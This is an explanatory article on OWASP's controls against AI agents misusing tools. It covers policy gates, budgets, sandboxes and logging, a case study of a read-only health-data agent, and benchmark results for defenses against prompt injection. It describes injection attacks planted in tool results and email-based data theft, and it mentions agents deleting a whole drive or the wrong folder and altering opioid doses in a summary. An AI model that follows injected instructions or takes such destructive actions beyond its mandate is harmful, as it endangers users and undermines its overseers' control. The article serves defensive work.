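OWASP recommends eight controls in its ASI02 entry, most of which limit or check a tool call before it runs. Velida quotes all eight in *Preventing Tool Misuse in AI Agents* and applies them to a chat agent for personal health data.

### The eight controls

OWASP starts with a least-privilege profile for every tool. The profile sets what data the tool can reach, where it can send data and how often the agent can call it. An agent that summarizes email, for example, would have no right to send or delete it. But a profile can't remove access that the job requires, such as the support agent's ability to send email.

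OWASP also recommends authenticating each tool call and requiring human confirmation of high-impact actions such as deletions and transfers. Every call needs authentication because a system that checks permissions only at startup may act on an outdated "allow" decision, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies explain. Before confirming, the person should see the agent's plan or a "dry-run diff", a preview of what would change. When the developer asked the agent to clear a cache, a preview could have warned them that the agent was about to delete the whole D: drive.

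Sandboxes and egress allowlists limit what a tool can reach while it runs. A sandbox is an isolated environment for running tools or code, and an egress allowlist lists the only network destinations a tool may send data to. In Unit 42's tests, an allowlist could have stopped the web reader from fetching a page on a private server. It would do less against theft by email, because the mail server has to be on the list and the network rule doesn't apply to the thief's address inside the message.

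The policy gate, which OWASP also calls an "Intent Gate", is software between the model and its tools that decides whether each call may run. It treats the model's output as untrusted. The gate checks arguments, enforces rate limits, issues short-lived credentials and can revoke access if the agent drifts. OWASP also expects it to validate the intent behind a call, which is much harder than checking a number.

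Usage budgets cap cost, call rate or tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for). An agent that exceeds its budget slows down or loses access, which stops a loop of expensive calls from running all night.

Short-lived credentials expire immediately after use and work only in one user's session. An attacker can't use a credential stolen after it expires, or use a hijacked session to get another user's access. Short-lived credentials don't protect against a bad call that the agent makes while the credential is valid.

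Under OWASP's "semantic firewall", developers refer to each tool by its full name and a fixed version, and the system refuses any call that doesn't make clear which tool it is for. This keeps out lookalike tools. The system should also check what a call means, not only its format, because a correctly formatted command to delete "old" records can still delete the wrong ones.

The last control is logging and drift detection. OWASP recommends keeping permanent logs of every call and monitoring for unusual call rates and suspicious sequences, such as a database read followed by an external transfer. The theft of customer records by email follows this pattern. Monitoring may detect a theft only after the data has gone, unless it can also pause the call.

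The threat model lists controls for T2 in Playbook 3, and they overlap heavily with these eight. OWASP adds real-time risk scoring, which restricts an agent's tools when warning signs such as unusual access patterns pass a threshold. A score based on user behavior could miss indirect prompt injection, because the user in such an attack is honest and may be acting as usual.

Playbook 3 also recommends detecting chains of commands that get around security policies, but doesn't explain how. Two other additions are more concrete. One is to reset or destroy the sandbox after each tool run, so nothing an attacker leaves there survives. The other is to add up resource use across agents, since several can overload a system together even if each stays within its own limit.

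### A booking agent's policy gate

An invented example shows why a gate needs both argument checks and budgets. Suppose an airline's gate limits each call to 10 seats and each customer to 20 seats a day. On the same day, the agent makes one call for 1 seat for one customer, one call for 500 seats for another, and 50 calls for 10 seats each for a third.

| Calls | Argument check: 10 seats per call | Budget: 20 seats per customer per day | Seats booked |
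|---|---|---|---|
| 1 call for 1 seat | Passes | Passes | 1 |
| 1 call for 500 seats | Refused | Not needed | 0 |
| 50 calls for 10 seats each | All 50 pass | 2 pass, 48 refused | 20 |

The argument check covers one call at a time, so it can't catch fifty individually acceptable bookings that add up to 500 seats. Only the budget stops them, because it keeps a running total.

The budget has to limit the right quantity. A cap of 60 calls a day would allow all fifty bookings. A budget based on seats would still leave the airline with two unwanted bookings totaling 20 seats, and an employee would have to approve an exception for a genuine group of 30.

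### An agent with 12 read-only tools

Velida's agent, Biotrackr, answers questions about its developer's activity, sleep, weight and food. Its 12 tools only read data. By Velida's own count, the agent meets five of the eight controls fully and three partly.

Making the tools read-only provides much of the protection. An attacker who hijacked the agent could expose data but not change or delete it, and there are no destructive actions for a person to approve. All the tools send their requests to one fixed address, which works as an egress allowlist with a single entry. Velida lists the tools in the program's code, so the agent can't pick up a lookalike tool while it is running.

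The policy gate, budget and logging controls are partly met. Velida put checks inside each tool instead of using a central gate. The checks reject date ranges over 365 days and cap each page of results at 50 records. This works as long as nobody forgets to add them to a new tool. To limit spending, the agent stores recent results so that repeated identical requests cost little. But it has no cap on calls per conversation, so an attacker could run up costs by changing the arguments each time.

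The conversation log records which tools the agent called but not the arguments. A similar log for the booking agent would not show whether it booked 1 seat or 500. Velida hesitates to record everything because the arguments could reveal health information.

The count of five may be too high. OWASP recommends credentials that expire immediately after use. Biotrackr uses automatically renewed tokens for its database, but its code attaches the same subscription key to every tool call. That key would still identify requests as coming from Biotrackr if an attacker had hijacked Biotrackr.

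Biotrackr is also an easy case. Velida considers the missing controls critical for agents that can write to databases or send email.

### Tests of policy gates

Researchers often test defenses against prompt injection on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does everyday tasks such as reading email or making bank transfers. An attacker plants an instruction in the result of a tool call. Researchers measure how often the attack achieves its goal and how many of the user's tasks the agent completes.

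*NetInjectBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that help run computer networks, compares defenses by testing three models against weak and strong attacks, with about 240 runs for each defense.

| Defense | Unsafe actions | Useful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 16.7% |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 25.6% | 72.7% |
| Second model pass to remove planted text | 10.0% | 84.6% |
| Policy gate | 0% | 99.2% |

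The gate stopped every unsafe action without making the agent less useful. It did so by requiring evidence of authorization that the planted text couldn't supply. The researchers assumed that the attacker could not tamper with this evidence, so the result may not hold if an attacker can edit the authorization records.

Microsoft's *Securing MCP*, an article that argues for a gate in front of tool calls, also gives evidence that safety instructions are weak. In Microsoft's internal test with 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial, the violation rate was 26.67% when the model had only written rules to follow.

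A gate works only as well as the policy it enforces. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) reports that a defense called CoDA kept the attack success rate on AgentDojo at 0%, even against attackers who adapted to it. But the tests used "oracle" policies, which means they assumed a correct policy for each task. The result is good evidence that software can enforce a correct policy, but a company still has to write one.

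In *ActGov*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) try to automate part of that work. A language model drafts rules from tool specifications, examples of normal tasks and records of failed defenses. A solver (a program that checks logical statements) then searches for any case where the rules would break a security requirement, and an administrator reviews the result. When the agent runs, the gate reduces each call to a short set of facts, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source, and applies the fixed rules to them.

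In their own tests on the AgentDojo and AgentDyn benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues found that ActGov consistently reduced the success rate of injection attacks while still letting the agent do its tasks, and that it significantly outperformed existing defenses. Earlier defenses include Progent, which applies least-privilege rules to tool names and arguments, and CaMeL, which holds the agent to a trusted plan and restricts where data can flow. The researchers argue that a plan fixed in advance can be too strict when the agent has to find the right target as it works. For example, an agent that pays a bill may learn whom to pay only by opening an email.

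Filters can prevent an agent from finishing ordinary tasks. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested PIGuard, which screens text for injected instructions, on the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro. A fixed set of attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time with no defense, and PIGuard reduced that to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks the model completed fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. Blocking all the fixed attacks is also weak evidence that PIGuard stops new ones, because newly generated attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time, more often than the fixed attacks had with no defense.

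Some attacks don't need a harmful tool call. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) scores an attack as failed if the policy refused every identifiable call that served the attacker's goal, but it still counts attacks that affect only the agent's answer to the user. A gate on tool calls can't be expected to stop those attacks, and it wouldn't stop the hospital agent that doubled opioid doses in a summary.

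These academic tests also leave out accidents. Zhang and colleagues assume that the user's request is trustworthy and that the danger comes from outside content, so their results don't show how a gate would handle an agent that misreads an honest request and deletes the wrong folder.

### Valid calls that add up to harm

A gate that checks each call separately would allow every step in the theft of customer records by email. The gate can instead keep track of earlier calls and where each piece of data came from, as ActGov does. A rule could then block any email that sends customer data to an address found in a support ticket.

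Such a rule is hard to get right. Genuine customers also put their addresses in tickets, so the shop would need an exception that lets each customer receive their own record. Whoever writes the rule must also foresee the harmful sequence, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may chain tools in ways nobody anticipated.

### Checking intent

Checking a call against the user's intent is harder when the user has left much of the task to the agent. AutoDojo grouped banking tasks by how much the user had specified and tested attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash with no defense in place. Attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action open, 23.2% for tasks in between, and 13.9% when the user specified everything. The groups were small, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the order was generally the same for other task areas and with defenses in place.

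If a user asks an agent to "deal with" an email about a bill, a gate has little to compare the agent's payment with. ActGov addresses this by working out from the original request which tools and resources the task needs and blocking everything else. It can also require further conditions to be met before a call runs if the target or the source of an argument is uncertain.

A language model still has to interpret the text and can make mistakes, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. They limit the damage by having the model choose from a fixed set of values, while ordinary software decides whether to allow the call. But if the model wrongly marks an attacker's address as trusted, the software will apply its rules to false information.

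### Tired reviewers

A company can send uncertain tool calls to a person for review, but reviewers get tired. OWASP covers this under T10, Overwhelming Human in the Loop. An attacker can flood reviewers with requests and false deadlines until they approve actions without checking them properly. Reviewers can also become careless without a flood of requests, like the employee who skimmed HelpDeskAI's draft because the agent was usually right.

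OWASP recommends automating low-risk approvals, putting the riskiest requests first, limiting notifications and spreading the work among reviewers. This depends on rating the risk correctly. HelpDeskAI's drafts looked routine, so a system that automated low-risk approvals might have sent them without review.

OWASP also suggests giving reviewers short AI-written explanations. These save time, but they can repeat the agent's misunderstanding. The preview that ASI02 recommends is safer if ordinary software produces it from the actual tool call, because the reviewer then sees the real recipient and attachment.

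### Newer guidance

Many agent platforms already let outside software intercept tool calls, but in different ways. OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* defines a common method, so a company can use the same policies on several platforms. Before an agent calls a tool, the platform pauses and passes the details to policy software. According to a press release carried by CIO Influence, the software can allow, deny or modify the action before it reaches production systems.

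Pillar Security's *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents*, a vendor's account of its part in version 0.1.0, lists two further responses, asking about the action and deferring it. The details passed to the software can include earlier turns as well as the current call, so a gate could check them for harmful sequences. The standard makes a gate easier to install, but the company installing it still has to decide what the gate should allow.

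On November 10, 2026, OWASP published *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, a broader manual for people who build and defend agents. It covers single agents and groups of agents, from system design to testing. The topics most relevant to tool calls are identity and access controls, and runtime protection.

Government advice largely agrees with OWASP. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance on May 1 with the Australian Signals Directorate and other agencies from the "Five Eyes" countries (the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The agencies call for strict least privilege and criticize permission checks that happen only once. Trent (2026), in *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, compares the guidance with ASI02 and finds that the guidance also supports just-in-time credentials and validation of tool responses. This agreement shows that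 experts share a view of good practice, but it is weaker evidence that the controls work than a test would be.

The agencies are stricter than OWASP about which tasks agents should do. They advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to consider whether a simpler solution would do. OWASP's controls allow for riskier work, with human approval for actions such as deletions and transfers. Biotrackr's 12 tools are read-only, but it might still not meet the agencies' standard because the tools access health data.
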